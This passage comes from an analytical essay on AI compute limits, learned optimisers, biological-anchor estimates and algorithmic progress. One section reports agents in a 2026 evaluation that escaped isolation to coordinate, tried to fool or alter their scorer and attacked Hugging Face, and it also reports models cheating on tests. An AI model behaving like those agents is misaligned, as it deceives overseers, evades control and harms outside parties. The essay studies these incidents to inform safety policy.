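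The Sokoban network is the stronger example of a learned optimiser, because it develops and revises a plan for reaching a goal. The language model chooses a rhyme in advance, which shows that it can look ahead, but not that it compares plans according to an objective of its own. The researchers did not find that either network pursued something other than what its training rewarded. Two networks are also too few to show how planning changes with scale.

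### What do the agent incidents show?

The behaviour of recent AI agents provides less evidence about internal search but more about unintended goals. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used simple monitoring of models' written reasoning to detect cheating in its tests. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) attributes the cheating to misalignment, because the models knew users did not want it and cheated anyway. This rules out a simple misunderstanding of the task but does not identify the goal behind the cheating.

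A much larger incident happened in July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation in which AI agents had to exploit weaknesses in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that, by mistake, could not be solved as intended.

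The agents already had a way to produce correct answers. But they assumed that the automatic scorer would reject any answer not obtained by the intended method, so they worked together to fool or alter the scorer. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not included such a check. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

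This looks a lot like ordinary reward-seeking. If training rewards a model for passing automatic tests, the model may learn to do whatever makes a test pass. A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) similarly suggests that the system was simply trying very hard to complete the task, and that communication and concealment were useful ways to do it. Impossible tasks would make this more likely. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* calls such tasks a standard way to produce this kind of reward-seeking, and cites an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs could not be exploited as intended.

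But a reward-seeking system can also have a learned objective. A system that plans how to get a passing score is an optimiser, and the score is its objective. If training also rewarded passing scores, the learned objective matches the training objective, and the failure is one of outer alignment, because the developers rewarded the wrong thing. The incident is not clear evidence of Kosoy's scenario, in which the learned optimiser has some other objective and follows the training objective only when this is useful.

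Some of the behaviour is harder to explain as each agent seeking its own reward. Cotra, who also took part in the investigation, notes that agents often helped others when this did not benefit their own task. Some ended their runs early so that the group could learn. Their objective might have been for agents in general to pass, or they might have been imitating how people behave in a team. Many agents were also copies of the same model with similar instructions, so an agent that gave up its own chance of passing could have expected others to benefit from the same methods.

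The evidence for deceptive alignment is weaker still. There is no sign that the agents wanted to protect an objective from future training, and Cotra writes that they made little effort to be sneaky or to plan for the long term. They did reason about how the evaluation would judge them and tried to make their behaviour look acceptable, so current systems can do part of what deceptive alignment requires. Their willingness to help other runs also suggests aims that extend beyond a single task.

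To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to change what the model expects a test to reward, compare versions with different training, or examine its internal workings. METR could not query or retrain the main model involved. The transcripts mostly provide evidence of the objective that a system's behaviour suggests, which Hubinger and colleagues distinguish from the objective it uses internally. METR has called for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how they arise from training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

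The incident is also little evidence about the effect of scale. The main model was one that OpenAI calls "highly-persistent", and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. That difference might come from more training compute or from training that rewarded persistence, and a compute limit would help only if it came from compute.

### Are learned optimisers misaligned by default?

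A more general argument might settle the question if observed behaviour cannot. Hubinger and colleagues point out that many objectives may fit the training data equally well, but only one is the intended objective. They conclude that most learned optimisers that do well in training will be misaligned. This is a counting argument, because they infer what training will probably produce from how many intended and unintended objectives fit the data.

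*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) objects that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never work. There are vastly more ways to fit a set of training images and fail on new ones than to fit them and succeed. Yet trained networks often do well on new images, because gradient descent does not choose at random among everything that fits. The number of misaligned objectives is therefore evidence of misalignment only if we also know which objectives training favours.

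This is a strong objection to counting every possibility equally. Evan Hubinger replied that we should count algorithms, giving simpler ones more weight, rather than all possible relations between inputs and outputs. A weighted count can explain why networks succeed on new images, since the algorithms that do so are often simple. Whether it also predicts misalignment depends on whether misaligned objectives tend to be simpler than the intended one.

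The 2019 paper argues that at least some misaligned objectives will probably be simpler than any fully aligned one, because there are many misaligned objectives and few aligned ones. But this may not hold for a network that already has a good understanding of what people want. Such a network could use its existing description of human wishes as its objective instead of needing a second complete one, and a pointer to that description might be very short.

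A deceptive system can also use this shortcut. It can consult its model of the world to find out what training rewards, and combine this with a simple objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues expect that both kinds of system could be simpler than one with the intended objective built in. Neither simplicity nor the number of possible objectives determines by itself which of the two training would produce.

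*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* correctly argues that a rich set of possible models contains some malign learned optimisers, even if they are a small fraction of the set. This is a good reason to look for guarantees, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

The comparison with evolution has similar limits. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution and AI training are too different for one to predict the other. Evolution selected genes, which influence the brain's structure and how it learns. It could not directly adjust what a person learned during their life, and most of that learning was lost when they died. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters that store a network's knowledge and goals. On this view, AI training is more like learning within a human life.

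Hubinger and colleagues already noted part of this difference, and added that early humans could not have learned about genes from anything they saw or heard, so evolution would have had to build the concept into their brains. A language model, by contrast, reads a great deal about what people want, which should make the intended objective easier for it to learn than genetic fitness was for humans.

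Defenders of the analogy can reply that people now know about genes and still don't try to spread them as widely as possible, so understanding an objective doesn't mean adopting it. But evolution has had little time to act on people who know about genes, whereas training can keep correcting a network after it has understood the task. The analogy still supports Kosoy's claim that training might discover ingredients its designers don't understand, but it does not show that the result would always be misaligned.

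### From "liable" to "necessarily"

Kosoy makes both a cautious and a strong version of this claim in her comment on *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*. She first writes that a learned optimiser is "liable to be unaligned regardless of the details of the outer loop" if training uses building blocks similar to today's. But when she defines the mesa-resource frontier, she says that TAI created this way is "necessarily unaligned".

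Her argument supports the cautious version. If training selects only on behaviour, it cannot guarantee the right objective, because a deceptive system can behave just as well as an aligned one. That does not mean the outcome is always bad. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways training could produce an aligned system. It could build the intended objective into the network, or make the network pursue whatever its own model of that objective describes. They also suggest training on situations designed to expose wrong objectives. For a complicated objective, they expect this to be very difficult, "though not impossible".

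We can reasonably treat "necessarily" as a simplifying assumption and ask what happens to the three frontiers without it. Dropping it changes nothing important in the earlier example, where an aligned design based on theory takes 10²⁵ FLOP and a learned optimiser takes 10²⁷. A limit of 10²⁶ might then prevent some learned optimisers that would have been aligned, but this is a minor drawback.

But suppose that the theoretical design takes 10²⁸ FLOP, and that a 10²⁷ FLOP training run sometimes produces an aligned system. The aligned-resource frontier is then also 10²⁷ FLOP, because the way to get aligned TAI with the least compute is to train a learned optimiser that happens to be aligned. A limit below 10²⁷ FLOP would prevent both aligned and misaligned TAI, and a higher limit would permit both.

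The decision would then depend on how likely misalignment is and how many developers attempt such runs. If each of ten projects had an independent 10% chance of producing a misaligned system, the chance of at least one would be about 65%. If they all used the same method, they might succeed or fail together, and the combined risk could be much closer to 10%. A government might reasonably forbid the runs in either case, because one misaligned system could be catastrophic. But with a 10% risk per project, most of the systems it prevented would have been aligned.

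## How much compute would a dangerous system need, and how fast is that amount falling?

Nobody has measured how much compute it takes to reach TAI, either by brute force (MRF) or with all the key algorithms (DRF). The best-known estimate of a similar quantity compares AI training with the human brain and its evolution.

### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. This amount is close to MRF, although Cotra did not assume that the model would be a learned optimiser or misaligned. She considered six biological comparisons, called anchors, and adjusted them for how well human engineering compares with nature.

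The evolution anchor is the assumption that training requires about as much computation as all animal brains performed during evolution. Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 summary by the AI-trends research organisation Epoch AI, reports that Cotra assumed about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that their average computing power was equal to that of a nematode, a tiny worm. Her median estimate is about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

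The lifetime anchor assumes that training resembles a child growing up. Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. She then raised the estimate about a thousandfold, mainly because AI learns less efficiently than people do. GPT-3, for instance, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physics that a neural network has to learn.

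The other four anchors start from the speed of the brain and estimate how much training a model of similar power would need:

training compute = F × H × N

F is the FLOP the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. H is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. N is the number of such trials, which grows with the number of parameters. Feedback is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take a year for a model that runs a company. With the same F and N, a horizon of one year takes about 30 million times as much compute as a horizon of one second. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

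Epoch AI lists her medians and the weight she gave to each anchor:

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome (as many parameters as the human genome has bytes) | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

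The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are much too low. The medians differ by a factor of ten trillion, so the table shows how little anyone knew in 2020 better than it shows where to set a limit.

Later work has revised parts of Cotra's analysis. She expected transformative AI around 2050, partly because she assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed only once every two or three years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an argument that this assumption made her date more than a decade too late, and puts her most recent estimate in the 2030s. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews criticisms of that anchor and proposes an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

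The evolution anchor may not be a safe upper bound, even though engineers can plan ahead and natural selection can't. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) points out that the anchor includes only the computation inside animals' brains. Animals also needed an environment to evolve in, and simulating one could add many orders of magnitude.

The anchor may also be too low because evolution may have been lucky. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that any intelligent observers will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however unlikely this was. Suppose it evolves on one Earth-like planet in a million. Inhabitants of such a planet might conclude from their own history that one planet's worth of evolution is enough, but engineers repeating the process might need a million attempts, which would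 raise the estimate from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

Other intelligent animals provide some evidence against extreme luck. Shulman notes in a set of slides that octopuses, crows and elephants share an ancestor that resembled a flatworm. Evolution therefore reached their level of intelligence more than once, which suggests that doing so was relatively easy from that starting point. But the final step to human intelligence could still have been hard, or evolution could have been lucky to produce the ancestor's nervous system.

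Even without these corrections, nobody could come near 10⁴¹ FLOP. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, Shulman and Bostrom calculated that matching the computing power behind the evolution of intelligence would take more than a century of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. If MRF were that high, a compute limit would be pointless because nobody could carry out the run it was meant to prevent.

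### What the brain implies about the direct route

The lifetime anchor is a better guide to DRF than to MRF. A child is born with an evolved brain that can already learn, so the 10²⁴ FLOP is a rough estimate of how much computation learning takes with the right algorithms. If a computer could run those algorithms as efficiently as the brain, and many copies of the result would be transformative, DRF would be at most 10²⁴ FLOP. It might be lower, since evolution need not have produced the design that requires the least computation.

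The estimate depends on how much computation a brain performs, which can be estimated by counting signals between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each one passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times per second. If each signal counts as one FLOP, the brain performs between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra took the synapse figures from Carlsmith's report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith compared several methods and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He considered values from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. Over 10⁹ seconds, that range gives a lifetime total between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP.

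In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argues that a dangerous system could need very little compute. He thinks the human cortex uses a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out and that large language models do not use. If he is right, intelligence in general does not require the enormous amounts of compute that language models need, and a small group with modest hardware might be able to build a very capable system once somebody finds the algorithm.

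Cotra gives a reason to doubt that this will happen soon. If researchers could easily find such an efficient design, they would probably have done so already, because it would save them a lot of money. She also argues that they would have to understand how the genome shapes the brain, or invent something equally good. This suggests that the discovery could take a long time, but it doesn't imply that the system would need much compute afterwards.

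A stronger objection is that the brain may be efficient in ways that a computer cannot copy without using much more compute. Evolution may also have given the brain much more than a learning algorithm, though the amount is limited because the human genome contains only about 750 megabytes of information, much of which has nothing to do with the brain. An estimate of DRF around 10²⁴ FLOP could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more in either direction.

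Even 10²⁴ FLOP is not a large amount by current standards. An H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the format commonly used for training. At that speed, one chip would need about 32 years, and a thousand chips would need about 12 days. At 40% of that speed, a thousand chips would need about a month.

### Are today's methods close to MRF?

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of training compute was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. Later models may have used more, but developers rarely publish these figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that training compute for leading systems has historically doubled about every six months.

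Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is about 500 times the compute of a human lifetime and half of Cotra's adjusted figure of 10²⁷. However, her anchors are for the algorithms of 2020, and Grok 4 came out five years after her report. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, matching Grok 4 with 2020 algorithms would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (5 × 10²⁶ × 3⁵). If it fell tenfold each year, matching Grok 4 would have taken 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, half of Cotra's median for a neural network with a short horizon.

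The methods in use might therefore already be near MRF. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that in five years AI went from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions, and that some large technology companies credit it with a substantial share of their code. The attack on Hugging Face is a more recent sign of what such systems can do. If MRF is only slightly beyond these systems, a limit has to be lower than the largest training runs companies have already completed.

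But MRF may still be far away. The agents in the Hugging Face attack could check within hours or days whether a method had worked, whereas changing the world on the scale of the industrial revolution may take skills for which feedback takes much longer to arrive. Cotra's median for a long horizon, 10³⁷ FLOP, is 200,000 times the higher of the two estimates for Grok 4. If MRF is that high, a limit near the largest existing runs would leave a wide margin below it, at least for a while.

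Or today's methods may never produce TAI at any scale, because gradient descent may have no path of small improvements from current networks to the missing ingredients. MRF would then be infinite. No dangerous learned optimisers would arise for a compute limit to prevent, and only the direct route would remain.

Recent evidence makes the last view harder to hold, since systems keep acquiring abilities that their makers did not program. It also counts against the lowest estimates of MRF. In 2020, Cotra reduced the probability of low values because companies could already have afforded such training runs and had not produced transformative AI. Companies have since trained models with far more compute, still without transforming the world economy. The plausible range remains wide, from slightly more compute than today to ten billion times as much.

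A regulator would have to choose a limit without knowing which view is right. Scher and colleagues think that setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low, so they propose 10²⁴ FLOP, less than many existing models used in training. This limit is a reasonable guard against a nearby MRF, but it equals Cotra's unadjusted estimate for a human lifetime, so it might provide no protection against the direct route.

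### How fast does the compute requirement fall?

Algorithmic progress lowers MRF over time. If a capability took 10²⁵ FLOP last year and takes 2.5 × 10²⁴ this year, progress is fourfold per year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this comparison that progress is two- to fivefold per year. It prefers the term "software progress" because better training data contribute as well as better algorithms.

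The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold per year between 2012 and 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues used results from many tests and estimated a fall of about sixfold per year. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated a still faster rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

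| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with existing capabilities | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200×, around an overall guess of 20× |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10× (the author's best guess) | 2× to 50× |

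The uncertainty ranges are not directly comparable. Those from Ho and colleagues are 95% confidence intervals, or combinations of such intervals for several families of models, while the last two are 80% ranges that rely on personal judgement. Together, the four rows run from twofold to fiftyfold progress per year.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher studied catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Others want to measure frontier progress, which is how far better algorithms raise the best performance achievable with a given amount of compute. Catching up may be easier because followers know the goal is achievable, can sometimes copy the method, and can train on the leading model's output.

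The catch-up rate matters most for a limit meant to keep existing capabilities out of reach. MRF is different because nobody has reached TAI yet, so developers have no finished system to learn from. The rate of progress at the frontier is the better guide to when someone will first reach TAI within a limit, and it may be slower than the catch-up rate. Once one developer has reached TAI, the catch-up rate is a guide to how soon others could follow.

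Estimates also differ by method. Scher used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each level of performance, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average was close to 60-fold. But the slopes for individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, and some lines went through only two or three models.

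A single inefficient model can distort such a line. Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach one of the levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with, by one estimate, far less compute. That difference is too large to come from a week of new discoveries. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to Scher that results this sensitive are unreliable, and initially thought that two models caused most of the effect. Scher repeated the analysis without them and obtained 44-fold instead of 57-fold, with the median still at 16. Shah accepted that his explanation was wrong and agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress.

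Scher and Shah made similar forecasts of how far the compute needed for one high test score would fall over the next year. Scher predicted about 20-fold and Shah about 13-fold. Shah added that the score would probably exaggerate real progress, since newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on such tests.

The statistical estimates also have problems. Ho and colleagues (2025) had to estimate how performance grows with compute before they could isolate the effect of better software, and they based that estimate on only 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. Epoch AI also describes Parker Whitfill's criticism that the usual calculation treats all companies as having equally good software at any given time, which could make the estimate up to nine times too high.

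### Why progress might slow down under a limit

All these estimates come from a period without a compute limit, and some of the progress probably depended on large training runs.

Some improvements raise efficiency more in larger models. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An extrapolation to 10²³ FLOP suggests that a modern transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient as the LSTM. Most of this gain comes from the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

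On this account, companies got much of their "algorithmic" progress by using a few good ideas at ever larger scale. Their existing algorithms would still work under a compute limit, but companies could gain from scaling them up only until they reached it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly reports that some improvements barely help small models, or even make them worse.

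The evidence for this is not very strong. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ FLOP is an extrapolation by a factor of at least 100,000. The experiments also left out improvements from post-training and did not test the effect of better data. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data may explain more easily than scale.

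Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, is another source of progress that a limit could weaken. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% as much training compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency because the usual calculation leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Developers could keep distilling existing models after a limit came into force. But distillation mostly brings a small model closer to its teacher's performance, so it would not by itself produce TAI unless a teacher had already reached it.

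Progress could also speed up if AI takes over AI research, because each improvement might help produce the next. In a common model of this process, the efficiency of AI multiplies by 2^r each time the total research done so far doubles. If r is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating, and if it is less than 1, the acceleration dies out. Epoch AI reports estimates of r both above and below 1. The author thinks an explosion of this kind is less likely than not because large improvements usually need large training runs, which a limit would make harder to do. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by the research organisation Forethought, models the same process. One of its starting assumptions is that only half of recent AI progress came from more compute. If so, the other half could continue even under a strict limit.

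### How long would a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP last?

Suppose that a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is meant to keep developers from matching what 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP bought in July 2025. They need a 500-fold improvement in efficiency. If compute requirements fall by a factor of g each year, this takes

log 500 / log g

years:

| Fall in compute per year | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 |
| 6× | 3.5 |
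| 16× | 2.2 |
| 60× | 1.5 |

The limit would last until early 2031 at the slowest of these rates, but only until autumn 2027 at sixteenfold per year. To keep the limit effective, regulators would have to lower it as quickly as efficiency improved. After one year of sixfold progress, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²³. Regulators would also have to know the rate of progress, which the estimates above show is hard to determine. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms as well, because a limit on compute does not stop this kind of progress.

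The table may also overstate the limit's effectiveness, because Grok 4 used compute inefficiently. On 29 September 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 had also scored at least 65, less than three months earlier, with about 130 times as much compute. By this measure, developers needed only another 3.8-fold improvement in efficiency to match that performance within 10²⁴ FLOP. That would take just over a year if efficiency improved threefold per year, or about six months if it improved sixteenfold per year.

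The 130-fold difference in training compute does not mean that algorithms improved that much in one summer, because xAI used far more than it needed and a test score does not capture everything a model can do. Still, the comparison shows that training compute is only loosely related to capability. A regulator who knew only the two FLOP counts would have thought one model far more dangerous than the other.

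Kosoy's argument depends on the gap between two frontiers, which progress can also change. In the earlier example, MRF was 10²⁷ FLOP and ARF, the compute needed for aligned TAI, was 10²⁵ FLOP. If MRF falls while ARF stays the same, a hundredfold improvement closes the gap. That takes 4.2 years if the improvement is threefold per year, 2.6 years if it is sixfold, and 1.7 years if it is sixteenfold. After that, any limit that permits aligned TAI would also permit a learned optimiser.

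ARF might fall as well. If training efficiency improves just as much for aligned systems, the gap between ARF and MRF will move down instead of closing, and a regulator could in principle keep lowering the limit to stay within it. But most work on efficiency today is for language models, and aligned TAI may need a different kind of algorithm, as Kosoy believes. If it does, MRF would fall faster than ARF.

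### Gradual improvement and sudden discovery

The rates in the table describe improvements to known methods. Better data, more efficient attention mechanisms and better training schedules reduce the compute that brute-force training needs, so they lower MRF. Discovering a missing ingredient would instead give developers another way to reach TAI, and the compute they needed could drop from MRF towards DRF as soon as they learned how to use it.

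Suppose MRF is 10²⁸ FLOP, DRF is 10²⁴ FLOP, and known methods become three times as efficient each year. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would then prevent a learned optimiser for about 4.2 years. But if somebody found the missing algorithms in the second year, the limit would be a hundred times too high to prevent unaligned TAI, and nobody could have predicted this from the first year's figures.

DRF doesn't fall as algorithms improve, because it already assumes the best ones. MRF cannot go below DRF, but steady improvements to today's methods could eventually bring it close, even without a dramatic discovery. Efficiency trends therefore cannot continue forever, though nobody knows where they will have to stop.

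Past progress includes both kinds of change, and the historical averages combine them. The transformer was a single idea, published in 2017, but its benefits arrived over many years as companies trained larger models. Someone who tested it only at 10¹⁵ FLOP would have measured a sixfold gain and might have thought it was an ordinary improvement. An idea still needed for general intelligence could look equally ordinary in a small experiment.

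If Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm learns well from little data, small versions should outperform ordinary networks on tasks where data are scarce. Developers might then have clear evidence that they had found something important before they trained a large system. That evidence would help a regulator only if the developers reported it, and they would have strong commercial reasons not to. A training run at 10²⁴ FLOP would not attract attention under a limit set for much larger runs.

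A regulator can guard against steady progress by starting with a margin and lowering the limit on a schedule. But no schedule is safe against a sudden discovery unless the limit is already below DRF, which would also rule out aligned TAI.

### Capability that the count leaves out

A limit could cover pre-training alone or all training. The difference matters because developers increasingly add capability in post-training, when they train the model further on selected examples, human feedback or tasks that a program can score. Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated that individual post-training improvements usually had the same effect as increasing training compute five- to thirtyfold. Ho and Berg (2025) found that training early models to reason at length improved their results on difficult science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would.

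Scher believes that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he studied, though Grok 4 is an exception. At that ratio, counting post-training adds little to the total. A developer could use 9 × 10²³ FLOP for pre-training and 10²³ for reasoning training, stay within a limit of 10²⁴, and on those tests match a model trained with about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but no reasoning training. A rule that ignored post-training would be even worse, because developers could use as much compute for it as they liked.

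Methods such as reasoning training may not work in very small models. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would have been wasted on GPT-2. But it already works in models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. It outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which came out seven and a half months earlier and took about ten times as much compute.

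The smaller model achieved this partly by writing much longer answers, and it cost more to use. Its developers had replaced some of the training compute with inference compute, the compute used to run a finished model. For this reason, Shah objects to including such models in estimates of algorithmic progress. He argues that training compute used to be a good measure of the resources a capability required, but that a reasoning model shifts part of that requirement to its users.

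The cost of giving a model extra time to reason may not matter much in judging whether it is dangerous. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working attacks on software for about $24 each, and many criminals could afford a hundred times as much. At those prices, the danger depends on whether the model can do the task at all, and extra time to reason can enable it to succeed.

Generating an answer with a model takes far less compute than training it. A model with 100 billion parameters and about 1.7 trillion training tokens takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a book-length answer of 100,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP (ignoring the extra compute that long texts need). Users could generate about 50 million such answers with the compute used to train the model. They could also run thousands of copies at once,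 and none of this would change the model's training compute.

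## Would an aligned system need more compute than an unaligned one?

Nobody has measured the alignment overhead of a transformative system. In the earlier examples, aligned TAI took either ten or ten thousand times as much compute as unaligned TAI, and whether a good limit existed depended on which of these invented numbers applied. In her comment on Barnett's post, Kosoy gave reasons to expect a small overhead and reasons to expect a large one, but she didn't give a figure for either.

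### Does better theory make alignment cheaper?

Kosoy expects a small overhead partly because solid theory should improve capability as well as alignment. Researchers who understand why a learning algorithm works can often make it more efficient, so an aligned design might need much less compute than a brute-force search.

But someone building an unaligned system could use the same theory. If better theory makes both kinds of system a hundred times as efficient, and the aligned one took ten times as much compute before, it still takes ten times as much. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect ARF to be below MRF, but it is little help in estimating the gap between ARF and DRF.

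Her other reason, which does concern that gap, is that a system able to transform the world must be able to model it well, including the people in it. It should therefore be able to work out what people value if it is motivated to, and this might take little extra compute compared with everything else it has to learn. But understanding human values does not make a system care about them, so the extra compute needed for alignment depends on what it takes to make the system care.

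Kosoy adds that an aligned system might not need to know human values in detail at first. It could hold off unaligned rivals, avoid irreversibly destroying information about what people value, and learn the details later. Training would then only have to produce a system that can compete while its final goal is still partly unspecified. She compares this to Paul Christiano's idea of strategy stealing.

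### The strategy-stealing assumption

The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move is never a disadvantage. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could make any opening move, then use that strategy as if they were the second player. Both players would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies this to AI. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous and gain a similar amount of "flexible influence". For instance, if an unaligned AI would get rich by designing better computer chips, an AI working for people could do the same and let its users decide later how to spend the money.

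The assumption compares groups with similar resources, so it implies only that an aligned system could compete once it exists. Creating that system might still take more compute. The game-theory proof also shows only that a strategy exists, and an aligned AI would have to find one.

In the comments, Wei Dai objected that human users make mistakes, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that pursues a goal with superhuman skill. People may also be unable to understand a subtle strategy, and then they can't steal it. Dai therefore saw a basic tension between competitiveness and corrigibility, by which he meant respect for the user's short-term preferences.

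Christiano replied that he had in mind preferences more like "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" than "start a car company". Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower preferences, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano was using narrow preferences to argue that the AI would be safe and broad ones to argue that it would be competitive. Christiano said that the narrow versions were intermediate steps in training. He said the finished AI would follow the preferences its user would have on reflection, and would learn from an even smarter AI which resources are useful.

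Another commenter, riceissa, listed six ways in which a preference can be "short" or "long" and asked why today's user should be happy with an AI that obeys a more reflective version of that user. The answer affects how much compute an aligned AI needs. If people must understand each plan before the AI carries it out, the AI will miss good plans and may need more compute to match a rival without that restriction. If the AI may act on what people would approve after reflection, it will miss fewer good plans, but people will have to trust its judgement of what they would approve.

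Dai also pointed out that flexible influence may not be enough if time matters. Christiano himself worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed sensible at the time. In that case the aligned side would lose ground even if alignment took no extra compute.

### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

Kosoy's main example of a safeguard that needs extra compute is her own method. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), she studies an agent that learns by acting and receiving rewards in a world where some mistakes are irreversible. She calls a state a trap if it permanently reduces what the agent can achieve.

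In her simplest example, an agent has two actions. Action *a* earns a reward of 1 each time. Action *b* leads to an inescapable state where the reward is always 0. In a second world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out safely, and any algorithm will fail badly in at least one of the two worlds.

To measure failure, Kosoy uses regret, the difference between the expected utility of the best possible policy and that of the agent. Utility is a weighted average of rewards in which later rewards count for less:

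utility = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here rₙ is the reward in round n, and γ is a number slightly below 1. The agent's planning horizon is about H = 1/(1 − γ) rounds. With γ = 0.99, H is 100, and a reward 100 rounds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does utility, and regret is the share of the maximum utility that the agent loses. Multiplying this share by H gives total regret. An agent learns successfully if total regret grows more slowly than H, because the share it loses then shrinks towards zero. If the agent falls into a trap, that share stays the same however long the horizon is.

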